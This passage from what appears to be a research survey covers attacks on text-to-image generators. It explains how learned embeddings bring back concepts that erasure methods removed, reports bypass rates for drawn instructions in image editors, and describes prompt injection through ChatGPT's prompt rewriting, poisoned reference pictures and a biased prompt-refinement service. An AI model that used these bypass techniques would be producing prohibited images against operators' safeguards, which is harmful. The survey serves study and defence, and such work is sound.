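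When the inverter converts the embedding of a real sentence to text, the new text's embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the original. For embeddings optimised by TEOI, the similarity was 0.75, so many of the vectors that an unconstrained search finds probably have no close equivalent in language.

Du and colleagues say that projecting token vectors to their nearest neighbours barely changes the encoder's output or the picture, but they give no measurements. This claim seems to conflict with *EDITOR*'s result. The two may be compatible, since TEOI projects during the search and starts from token vectors, which are much closer to the vocabulary than the encoder's output is.

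The paper's limitations section leaves transfer to black-box systems for future work, but its appendix reports a test of it on two commercial services. Du and colleagues developed 300 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL, covering six categories of sensitive content, after changing TEOI's objective to match MMA's. About 68% of the prompts passed Midjourney's filters, but only 38% also produced the intended image in at least one of four attempts. The figures for Leonardo.Ai were 94% and 76%. MMA's success rates were 32% on Midjourney and 72% on Leonardo.Ai, so TEOI's advantage nearly disappears when both attacks have the same objective. Du and colleagues describe Leonardo.Ai as a customised version of Stable Diffusion XL, so its result is weak evidence that the attack transfers to an unfamiliar model.

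### Who can use an embedding input

PEZ and TEOI produce text that anyone can type, but a vector found by textual inversion or SAGE is useful only to someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) or uses a service that accepts embedding files.

People who run their own model can also switch off its safety checker, so they rarely need an adversarial vector to get a prohibited picture. They may use one anyway to study the model, or to test whether it can still generate something that concept erasure was meant to remove.

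A service that accepts embedding files is more vulnerable. Its prompt checker would receive only a name such as "my-songbird", so only the image checker could catch the butterfly. None of the studies described here tests an adversarial vector on a hosted service, so they provide no bypass rate for this route.

Vectors are also tied to the model they were computed for. Gal and colleagues used theirs in a separate image-editing program, but it was built on the same generator. A vector of 768 numbers cannot be used in a model whose token vectors have a different length, and even a vector of the right length has unpredictable effects with a different encoder. An attacker who prepares a file therefore has to know which model the victim uses.

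### Shared embedding files

A learned vector of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so it is easy to share. Gal and colleagues said they would publish their new words along with their code, and using a stranger's file is convenient for anyone who doesn't want to train a vector.

The recipient cannot read the vector, so someone could pass off a file trained on something else as a watercolour style for birds. Looking up the nearest tokens might expose a crude deception, but the conversion losses described above suggest that those tokens can be a poor guide to what a vector does. Generating test images is more informative, although it would miss a vector that produces unexpected images only when the prompt also contains certain words.

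There is little evidence that this is a real problem. SAGE's overwriting vectors show that one vector can dominate a prompt, and Liu and colleagues found some that produced prohibited material from innocent prompts. But they made the vectors and supplied them to the generator themselves. In the paper's description, the vector joins the text encoder's output, whereas textual inversion supplies its vector before the encoder's layers, so SAGE's vectors would probably not work in an ordinary textual inversion file without changes. The closest support from textual inversion is Gal and colleagues' finding that vectors far from real words weaken the rest of the prompt.

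None of these studies examines a public collection of embedding files, reports how many files do something other than what their labels describe, or documents a case in which one harmed someone. Users would also notice an obvious attack quickly, since a person who loads a watercolour style and gets cars will delete the file. A more plausible victim is an automated service that loads files and delivers pictures without anyone looking at them.

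### Computing time and hardware

The papers give more detail about hardware than about time.

| Method | Hardware | Work for one target | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | Two V100 processors | 5,000 steps | About two hours |
| SAGE, added vector | One V100 | Up to 250 steps | None |
| SAGE, starting noise | One V100 | Up to 500 steps | None |
| SAGE, ordinary text | One A100 | Up to 100 steps for each of ten words | None |
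| PEZ, prompt for a picture | None given | 3,000 steps | None |
| TEOI, Stable Diffusion | One A800 | No figure | None |
| TEOI, StyleCLIP | One A800 | No figure, after training the inverter | Two weeks for the inverter |

The number of steps is a poor measure of running time, because each method does different computation in a step. A PEZ step takes one forward and one backward pass through a text encoder. Textual inversion also runs the denoiser, once for each photograph in the batch. SAGE has to generate an image at every step for its classifiers to score, so its 250 steps may well take longer than PEZ's 3,000. For PEZ, Wen and colleagues report only one running time, about five minutes for a small language task.

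An attacker has to spend the two weeks on TEOI's inverter only once. Du and colleagues say that eight processors and lower numerical precision reduce this to less than a day. They also argue that one inverter would work for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, because all three use the same CLIP encoder. But Wen and colleagues paired version 2 with a different encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H, in their experiments, which contradicts the claim for that version. The version of TEOI that projects to tokens needs no inverter.

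## 2023 to 2024: what concept erasure removed and what it left

People who run their own generator can switch off its safety checker, so in 2023 several research groups tried to build the safeguard into the model itself. Their method, called concept erasure, changed the model's weights to stop it from drawing a chosen concept. If this worked, a company could publish a generator and be sure that nobody could use it to imitate a particular artist's style.

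Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that their method removes a concept permanently, "so it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The main alternative was to remove explicit images from the training data and train a new model, which took 150,000 hours of processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 explicit images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reduced the number to 134 with 1,000 short training steps and no training images.

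### Guidance, weight editing and fine-tuning

Some methods leave the weights alone and steer each image away from the concept during generation. The simplest is the negative prompt, which puts the unwanted concept $n$ where classifier-free guidance normally has the empty prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)\bigr]$$

With "Van Gogh" as $n$, every step moves the picture away from what the model would draw for that name. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a separate safety term, whose size depends on the time step and on how the prompt's noise estimate compares with the unwanted concept's. Both methods take little compute, but anyone running the model can leave them out.

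Weight editing changes the model in a single calculation. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) works on the cross-attention matrices, which turn prompt vectors into the keys and values that the denoiser reads. For such a matrix $W$, with original value $W^*$, it solves a least-squares problem:

$$\min_W\;\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-v_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W^*c_j\rVert^2$$

The $c_i$ are embeddings of the concepts to erase, the $v_i$ are the outputs wanted in their place, and the $c_j$ are embeddings of concepts to keep. A formula gives the best $W$ directly, so UCE needs no training.

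Fine-tuning continues the model's training with a new loss. Ablating Concepts trains the model to draw something broader or similar in place of the concept, such as an ordinary painting for a Van Gogh. Selective Amnesia substitutes pictures chosen by the operator, and Forget-Me-Not reduces the denoiser's attention to the concept's tokens. Most of these methods change the denoiser, but others change the text encoder. An altered text encoder has the advantage that other generators built on CLIP can use it too, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out.

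### Training a model to avoid an art style

ESD is a fine-tuning method. Its starting point is a rule for making an image $x$ less likely the better the concept $c$ describes it:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. If the original model is equally likely to draw either of two images but assigns one twice the probability of being a Van Gogh, then with $\eta=1$ the new model is half as likely to draw that image as the other.

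Bayes' rule turns the gradient of the logarithm of this expression into

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,\bigl[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\bigr]$$

The denoiser's noise estimates can stand in for these gradients, apart from a scaling factor. ESD therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original model and uses its estimates, with and without the concept, to compute a target for the new one. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a point of comparison, writes out the loss. In the notation used above, it is

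$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)]\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

Suppose that at one point in the latent, the original model's estimate is 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.24 for "Van Gogh". With $\eta=1$, the target is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If the estimate for the empty prompt stays the same, guidance at a scale of 7.5 then gives 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.04 = −0.10, where the original model would have given 0.50. The artist's name still shifts the estimate by 0.30, but in the opposite direction, which moves the picture away from his style.

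Gandikota and colleagues found that changing only the cross-attention layers erased Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles nearly unchanged. Changing the other layers also removed traces of his style from pictures in many other styles.

In one study, 13 participants saw five real works by a modern artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made another image. The ordinary model's imitations averaged 3.21, close to real works by a similar artist (3.16) and not far below other works by the same artist (3.85). The average fell to 1.12 with ESD, compared with 2.00 with SLD and 2.22 with negative prompts. ESD's images therefore resembled the artist's work much less than a similar artist's work did, which suggests that ESD removed more than the features that distinguish one artist.

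Whole objects were harder to erase. The researchers erased ten classes of object, one per model, and used an image classifier to check 500 pictures of each class. On average, recognition fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and to 63.2% for the other nine. The model meant to erase churches still drew recognisable ones 54.2% of the time, sometimes just leaving off the crosses. Erasing the French horn cut its recognition to 0.4%, but also cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. *All but One* (2023) similarly criticised ESD for replacing erased concepts with unrelated content and disturbing the layout of other pictures.

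A higher $\eta$ makes the erasure stronger but also lowers recognition of ordinary objects. In tests on one prohibited category, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of the unwanted images and lowered recognition by 7%. At $\eta=3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta=10$ they were 92% and 34%.

The loss also has a gap that none of these tests could reveal. It directly constrains the model's response only to $c$, the embedding of the concept's name, and not to other embeddings, even ones that lead to the same picture.

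### Erased concepts return under other embeddings

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for that gap. They left each erased model's weights unchanged and replaced the concept's name with an embedding input, a vector learned from example pictures. The table gives average recognition rates for the same ten object classes.

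| Method | Kind | With the object's name | With a learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Guidance | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| SLD, medium strength | Guidance | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| UCE | Weight editing | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Fine-tuning | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Ablating Concepts | Fine-tuning | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Selective Amnesia | Fine-tuning | 10.6% | 40.3% |

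The unaltered model scored 77.9% when prompted with the objects' names. Across the seven erasure methods, the average score was 9.89% with the names and 57.94% with the vectors. With the vectors, the guided models returned to the unaltered model's score, and the models with changed weights reached between 52% and 77% of it.

Art styles also came back. Fifty people rated how closely pictures matched a style on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average across the erased models rose from 1.31 to 3.7. This was higher than the rating for pictures the unaltered model generated from the artist's name, probably because a vector fitted to a few paintings can specify a style more closely than a name does. Recognition of two film actors' faces rose from about 8% to 67%.

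Pham and colleagues concluded that their approach fully circumvents all seven methods, but that claim is too strong for some objects. Even with a learned vector, Forget-Me-Not's models produced no recognisable churches or springer spaniels, and only 2% of Selective Amnesia's chainsaw images were recognisable. The methods may have removed these concepts, but a model too damaged to draw anything well would also score zero. Recognition rates for the erased object alone are not enough to tell which happened.

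Pham and colleagues overstated the methods' success in calling all of them effective when a prompt names the concept. With a negative prompt, the model still drew recognisable French horns 62.4% of the time, and with Selective Amnesia it still drew churches 56.2% of the time. ESD's results also vary between papers. When prompts named churches, they appeared in 0.8% of Pham and colleagues' ESD images, compared with 54.2% in the original ESD paper. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that models edited with ESD to erase churches still drew them. Differences in prompts or training settings could explain the variation.

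The attacker in these experiments has the model's weights, example pictures and a fair amount of computing power, so the results provide little evidence about a website that runs an erased model and accepts only typed text. They do contradict the original claim, which was about people who have the weights. Such people could also fine-tune the concept back into the model, but Pham and colleagues considered that route trivial and ruled it out.

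The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about attacks through text. It found that safeguards inside the model work fairly well when a prompt names the unwanted concept and less well when it leaves the word out. In February 2025, however, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* still repeated the older belief that ESD makes erased concepts irrecoverable.

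### Suppressed or removed

Pham and colleagues suspect that erasure works as a kind of input filter. The name "Van Gogh" no longer produces the style, but the denoiser can still generate it from another embedding. This fits how the methods are built, since ESD's loss and UCE's first sum both refer to particular embeddings.

Learning a vector from pictures of a concept might teach the model something new. The vector has only 768 numbers, far too few to store the pictures, but it could combine things the model can already draw. A generator that had completely lost the concept of a butterfly might still assemble something like one from wings, antennae and a moth's body.

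To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two small generators on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left one digit out of the second generator's training data. Learned vectors worked much worse for the omitted digit, and they also worked worse in Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably missing from its training data. Both results support the view that the erased models had kept most of what they needed to generate the erased concepts. However, a digit generator is very different from Stable Diffusion, and the results don't rule out that a vector can supply part of a missing concept.

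Vectors learned on erased models also produced Van Gogh's style in the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pham and colleagues take this as further evidence that erasure only moves a concept to different embeddings. It is weaker evidence than the digits, because the vectors would also work there if they built the style from colours and brushstrokes that both models can draw.

A decisive test would compare a model that had butterflies erased with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Both would get the same example pictures and the same number of search steps. If the erased model produced butterflies sooner or more accurately, some knowledge of butterflies must have survived in it. If the two did equally badly, erasure would have worked as well as never teaching the model the concept. For a full-size generator, this test would require training again from scratch, which erasure was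 meant to avoid.

An easier test could check whether the erased model draws details missing from the examples. For instance, every photograph used to learn the vector might show a butterfly with its wings open. If the erased model then drew the underside of the closed wings correctly, that detail must have come from the model. Pham and colleagues placed recovered concepts in new scenes, and the erased models performed about as well as the original, as measured by CLIP. This tests whether the vector combines with other words, but not whether the model retains information about the concept beyond what the examples contain.

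### Erasing the substitutes too

If an erased concept survives under other embeddings, a defender can look for those embeddings and erase them as well. The aim can be written as

$$\min_\theta\;\Bigl[\max_{c'}R_\theta(c')+\lambda D(\theta,\theta^*)\Bigr]$$

where $R_\theta(c')$ is how strongly the model still draws the concept when given the embedding $c'$, $D$ is how much its other pictures have changed, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The inner search plays the attacker and the outer one repairs the model. Nobody can check every embedding, so in practice the defender finds a few bad ones, erases them and searches again. The cost comes from neighbouring concepts. Embeddings that evoke a church lie near ones that evoke a castle or a town hall, and each one the defender erases may damage them.

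RECE, a 2024 extension of UCE, computes an embedding that still evokes the concept after UCE's edit, edits that one too, and repeats the cycle. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same prohibited subjects. They measured the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two images shows the prohibited content. Averaged over four categories, the ratio was 83% for the unaltered model, 54% with UCE and 35% with RECE.

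RECE's extra searching changed ordinary pictures more than UCE did. Their FID rose from 16.60 with UCE to 23.05 with RECE, and their CLIP score fell from 29.65 to 28.35, compared with 30.97 for the unaltered model. RECE left the model unusable when the researchers tried to erase a longer list of cartoon characters or political figures.

RECE has a clear advantage in this test, but the prompts were ordinary descriptions. The test did not include a new search for embeddings that RECE had missed, which is the attack RECE was built to resist.

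### Nine defences on one model

The benchmark tests nine defences of all three kinds. Each defence had to remove four categories at once, whereas most erasure studies remove one concept at a time. For the guidance and editing methods, the researchers specified each category with ten keywords. The first four columns of figures in the table are risk ratios.

| Method | Kind | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing | Illegal | FID | CLIP score |
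|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | | 30.97 |
| Negative prompt | Guidance | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 15.82 | 29.83 |
| SLD | Guidance | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| Safree | Guidance | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 17.58 | 29.99 |
| UCE | Weight editing | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| RECE | Weight editing | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 23.05 | 28.35 |
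| SPEED | Weight editing | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| SafetyDPO | Fine-tuning | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 15.82 | 30.00 |
| MACE | Fine-tuning | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | Fine-tuning | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 12.11 | 30.48 |

Only MACE kept all four categories below 20%, and it changed ordinary pictures the most. TRCE nearly eliminated sexual images, but 40.1% of the prompts about illegal acts still worked. The guidance methods greatly reduced violent images but had very little effect on sexual ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing a model's visual layers suits sexual images because they look relatively alike, while categories with more varied images need other methods.

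Results also differed for the cartoon characters and political figures, which the researchers erased in separate tests. TRCE reduced the risk ratio for the characters from 82.6% to 15.7%, and MACE reduced it to 28.1%. No other method got below 54.5%, and SafetyDPO's training failed, as RECE's had. Political figures were easier to erase for the methods that change weights. MACE reduced their risk ratio from 91.4% to 0.5%, TRCE to 5.9%, SPEED to 20.1% and UCE to 23.9%, but guidance left it at 64% to 67%.

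Each prompt has two chances to fail, so the ratios are higher than per-image rates would be. The FID figures compare each defended model's pictures with the unaltered model's for 3,000 ordinary captions, so they measure change more than loss of quality. They can't be compared with FIDs measured against real photographs, such as those in the homoglyph experiments. MACE's fall in CLIP score is better evidence of harm, because it means the pictures fitted their captions less well.

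The benchmark's conclusion that stronger protection reduces quality holds for UCE, RECE and MACE. TRCE is a large exception, with some of the lowest risk ratios and the smallest change to ordinary pictures. Four of the benchmark's six authors also worked on TRCE, and the captions for the FID test come from TRCE's evaluation, so an independent test of that result would be useful. The benchmark's automatic image judge is 91.8% accurate on average, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

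These ratios are for plain descriptions of the prohibited content, so a determined attacker could probably achieve higher ones. They differ from ESD's early results partly because the erased concepts differ in scope. A French horn has one usual name and one shape, but "disturbing content" has neither, and ten keywords cover only part of it.

### Erasure in newer generators

Work on concept erasure from 2026 has moved to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. These models predict a velocity, the direction in which to move a noisy latent towards an image, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise. *FlowErase-RL* treats erasure as a reinforcement learning problem, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) aims to erase several concepts together.

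*FlowErase-OPD* uses older methods for comparison, including one that applies ESD's loss to velocities and penalises attention to the concept's tokens, and DVE, which needs no training and treats a concept as a direction in the velocity field. The first method's attention penalty ties the erasure to the concept's name, as ESD did. A learned vector, or a description that evokes a butterfly without naming it, need not contain those tokens, so these generators need the test that Pham and colleagues applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

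## 2022 to 2026: language models in front of the generator, and prompt injection

Suppose someone gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "a bird on a branch, ignore the bird and draw a butterfly". The text encoder turns "ignore" into vectors just as it does "branch", and the denoiser uses all of them. The picture will probably show a bird, a butterfly or both, because the prompt names both. The model learned from captions, which describe pictures and rarely contain instructions.

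Prompt injection requires a system that follows instructions and reads text from more than one source. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to applications that combine a developer's instructions and other people's material in a single text, with no reliable boundary between them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines direct injection as the user typing the rogue instruction. In indirect injection, the instruction is in material that the system reads while working for an innocent user. An early diffusion model run on its own offers little scope for either, since it reads a single description from one person, who can ask directly for the image they want.

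### Words added to DALL-E 2 prompts

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people more diverse. The announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, said the technique worked "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, but did not explain how.

Users worked out from lettering in the pictures that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. Andy Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian" (Offert and Phan, *A Sign That Spells*, 2022). Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). DALL-E 2 usually garbled its lettering, so a legible word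 was good evidence that the word was in the prompt the model received. An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts.

Offert and Phan objected that this changed the user's prompt and left the model as it was. DALL-E 2 still did not follow instructions, and the added word only completed the user's sentence. But users could no longer assume that the generator received their prompts as typed. The evidence from users consists of individual pictures, with no count of how often the added words appeared.

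### ChatGPT as the author of the prompt

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how, in ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 talks to the user and writes the prompt that DALL·E 3 receives. GPT-4 adds detail to vague requests, removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects generically and specifies attributes of people.

This made both kinds of injection possible. A user could ask GPT-4 to disregard OpenAI's rules for writing prompts. A travel article pasted into the conversation could contain a hidden instruction for the language model to replace every bird with a butterfly. In either case, the injection would change the description DALL-E 3 receives, so DALL-E 3 itself would not have to follow the injected instruction.

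Rewriting was unreliable even without an attacker. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. It also scored how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. GPT-4's rewrites scored 60.8 with untuned instructions and 64.0 with tuned ones. A second rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without it, partly to avoid delays. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but they suggest that GPT-4 often failed to follow the operator's rules by accident, so those rules were probably weak protection against someone trying to make it break them.

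### One model that reads and draws

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, so the same model could interpret a request and draw the result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that the model can also transform input pictures and follow detailed instructions. Editing models from several companies also accept instructions drawn on the picture. A user can circle a bird, draw an arrow to it and write "make this blue", and the model has to distinguish these instructions from marks that belong to the scene.

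Later safeguards cover images as well as text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card lists classifiers for input images, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a monitor that checks all text and images supplied to the generator. These checks screen for content policy violations, so they are unlikely to stop a hidden request to turn a bird into a butterfly, which violates no such policy.

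### Users who override the operator

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image-editing models obey prohibited instructions that the user draws on a picture while leaving the text box empty. The benchmark contains 1,054 marked pictures in 15 categories of prohibited edits. The table gives the results for four commercial models.

| Model | Requests that passed the safeguards | Valid edits rated highly harmful |
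|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 97.5% | 73.8% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3% | 52.0% |

The first figure is a bypass rate, although Hou and colleagues call it the attack success rate. The second figure is closer to an attack success rate. Their judge was Gemini 3 Pro, which comes from the same family as Nano Banana Pro, although they also compared its verdicts with those of other models and people. On part of the benchmark, Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 rejected most requests written as text, so the safeguards worked much less well on pictures.

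The proposed defence uses the language part of the editing model to check each request before the edit begins. In a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit with no other safeguard, this reduced the bypass rate from 100% to 66.9%. The rate fell to 8.1% in one category but stayed at 100% in another. Hou and colleagues describe the result as comparable to commercial systems, which is true of the bypass rate, but 61.7% of the requests still led to valid and highly harmful edits, compared with 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5.

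The user in this experiment is the attacker. A third party could exploit the same ability by hiding an instruction in a picture that someone else wants to edit, but the user would then also type a request, and the model would have to reconcile the two. The benchmark doesn't test that conflict, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a third party would succeed.

### Third parties and faint marks

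Indirect injection is better documented for models that answer in text. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), instructions placed in photographs made GPT-4-turbo output text chosen by the attacker instead of describing the scene. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that common defences against prompt injection, including perplexity filters, don't examine pixels. This work shows that the part of a system that reads images is vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often the attack would change the images the system generates.

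*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest measurement on image editors, though it uses a faint mark instead of a written instruction. The attacker runs a cheap image service and hides a logo in the background of the pictures it returns. The user doesn't notice the logo and takes the picture to a trusted editor. If the user asks for a car, the editor may draw one with the hidden logo on it. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because such editors regenerate the entire picture even for a small change, and can treat a weak pattern as part of the request.

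They tested six harmless designs (four well-known logos and two custom patterns), with 100 pairs of prompts for each. The mark changed each affected colour value by only 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. After editing, the design appeared on an object in 52.3% of pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% from GPT Image 1.5. Without the mark, it appeared in an average of 2.7%. Well-known logos worked better than the custom patterns, probably because the editing models had already learned which products the logos belong to.

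These averages come from requests selected for their relevance to the logo. In a separate test, a car maker's logo appeared in 45% of pictures when the user asked for a car but only 4% when the user asked for a bag. If one request in 20 were for a car and the rest behaved like those for bags, the logo would appear in about 6% of pictures. The mark also needs a plain background, because the editor rarely picked it up in a detailed picture. Sun and colleagues judged invisibility with a formula for what an average viewer can notice, not by asking people.

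Their defence, which replaces the whole background with a newly generated one, worked 87.4% of the time. It would suit a picture with a blank wall behind the subject, but not one whose landscape the user wants to keep.

None of these studies measures how often instructions hidden in a web page or document change the picture a chatbot draws. Such changes are plausible given how the systems are designed, and the experiments with text support this by analogy.

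### Altered reference pictures

Many generators accept a reference picture along with the prompt, for example to copy the style of a painting. A common add-on for this purpose is the Image Prompt Adapter. An image encoder, usually CLIP's, turns the reference into vectors, and the adapter gives the denoiser a second cross-attention layer for them:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K',V')$$

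$K$ and $V$ come from the text, $K'$ and $V'$ come from the reference picture, and the weight $\lambda$ controls how much the picture influences the output.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, studied what happens when a third party supplies the reference image. The attacker posts a slightly altered copy of a popular painting online. A user downloads it, submits it to an image service and gets prohibited content. The user sees nothing wrong with the painting, so the service gets the blame. Text attacks are poorly suited to this because few people would copy a prompt full of garbled words.

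The weakness is in the image encoder, which can give very different vectors to two pictures that look the same to a person. In a harmless version, the attacker starts with a picture of a bird, $x$, and looks for a near-copy $x'$ that the encoder treats like a picture of a butterfly, $x_t$:

$$\min_{x'}\;\mathrm{dist}\bigl(f(x'),f(x_t)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

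Here $f$ is the encoder and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value, which was 8 on a scale of 255 in the main tests. Like the query-free suffix attack on text, this search never runs the generator.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step moves some number in the encoder's output by 0.00001. If every value changes by eight steps and all the effects point the same way, the output moves by about 12. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.03. Gradients tell the attacker which direction to choose for each value. (A real encoder isn't this simple, since the effect of one change depends on the others.)

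Chen and colleagues paired each of 20 paintings with 50 text prompts. The table gives the share of pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker classified as prohibited, as ranges across five combinations of generator and adapter.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Original painting | Altered painting | Prohibited picture as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1–0.7% | 1.1–21.7% | 2.4–22.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6–4.5% | 41.8–86.5% | 58.0–94.8% |
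| 0.75 | 1.7–6.6% | 76.0–94.8% | 92.8–100% |
| 1.0 | 3.6–7.0% | 77.0–95.8% | 95.6–100% |

The last column shows roughly the best the attack can do, and the altered paintings come fairly close to it at higher weights. A user who raises the weight to copy a style more faithfully therefore also strengthens the attack. The safety checker is built on CLIP, as are the encoders under attack, so it isn't an independent measure. A separate nudity detector gave lower figures at full weight, 54.1% to 81.4%, compared with at most 2.0% for the original paintings.

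The attack also worked on a program that shows how clothes would look on a person. The safety checker flagged 83.3% of the pictures made with altered photographs of garments, compared with 5.4% of those made with the originals. Chen and colleagues also report success on two live services, including this program's online demo, for which they show an example but no rate. Their experiments assume that the service receives the altered file in a lossless format, but many websites compress or resize pictures, which might remove some of the changes. The experiments also involve no real users, so it is unknown how many people would download an altered copy.

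Filters and concept erasure only partly help the user. A filter could detect many altered paintings by the similarity of their vectors to a prohibited term, but the user would get a refusal for what looks like an ordinary painting. ESD reduced prohibited content without restoring the picture the user wanted, and it became less effective as the weight increased. On a model altered by ESD, Chen and colleagues found that the text attack Ring-A-Bell produced prohibited pictures at most 39.8% of the time, while an altered reference did so nearly 80% of the time once the adapter was attached. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that erased concepts return under other embeddings.

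The proposed defence retrains the encoder on altered pictures so that their vectors stay close to those of the originals. With this encoder, an altered painting gave results much closer to what the user expected, and raising the weight made little difference. The defence balanced safety and faithfulness about as well as ESD and negative prompts did, and better than SLD. But retraining makes the encoder differ from the one the adapter was built for, so harmless references lose some influence too. Chen and colleagues warn that a different kind of alteration might get past the defence.

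### A prompt-improvement service with an agenda

Some services take a short prompt and add words that tend to produce better pictures, such as "highly detailed". The user expects the service to change the prompt, so one with an agenda doesn't need to hide instructions anywhere. Kou, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *RAt*, built one that steers pictures towards a chosen target, for instance by making a "phone" more likely to be an Android phone. Its aim is

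$$\max_{p_{adv}}\;\Pr(x_{adv}\mid c)-d(p_{usr},p_{adv})\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x_{adv})>Q(x_{usr})$$

where $c$ is the target, $p_{usr}$ and $p_{adv}$ are the user's prompt and the altered one, $x_{usr}$ and $x_{adv}$ are their pictures, $d$ is the difference in meaning and $Q$ is picture quality. (The paper's formula puts the ordinary refined prompt in the distance term, but the search can't change that prompt, so it presumably means the altered one.) The quality condition matters because a user who gets a better picture has less reason to be suspicious.

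RAt first refines the prompt in the ordinary way. It then replaces "phone" with "Android" in a private copy and generates ten pictures as examples of the target. Next, it restores the user's words and searches for substitutes for the words that refinement added, choosing ones that make such pictures more likely. The search uses the same smoothly varying word weights as ATM and a loss like that of textual inversion. A further term penalises words closely linked to the target, so the search can't simply add "Android" at the end.

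The tests covered people, food, phones and rooms, with 50 prompts for each subject and ten pictures per prompt. Bias is the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the name of the target. The table shows the results for food, phones and rooms on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Target | User's prompt | Ordinary refinement | RAt | Target named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 22.4 | 23.5 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
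| Android | 21.9 | 23.1 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| Meat | 20.8 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| Vegetable | 21.1 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| Lounge | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
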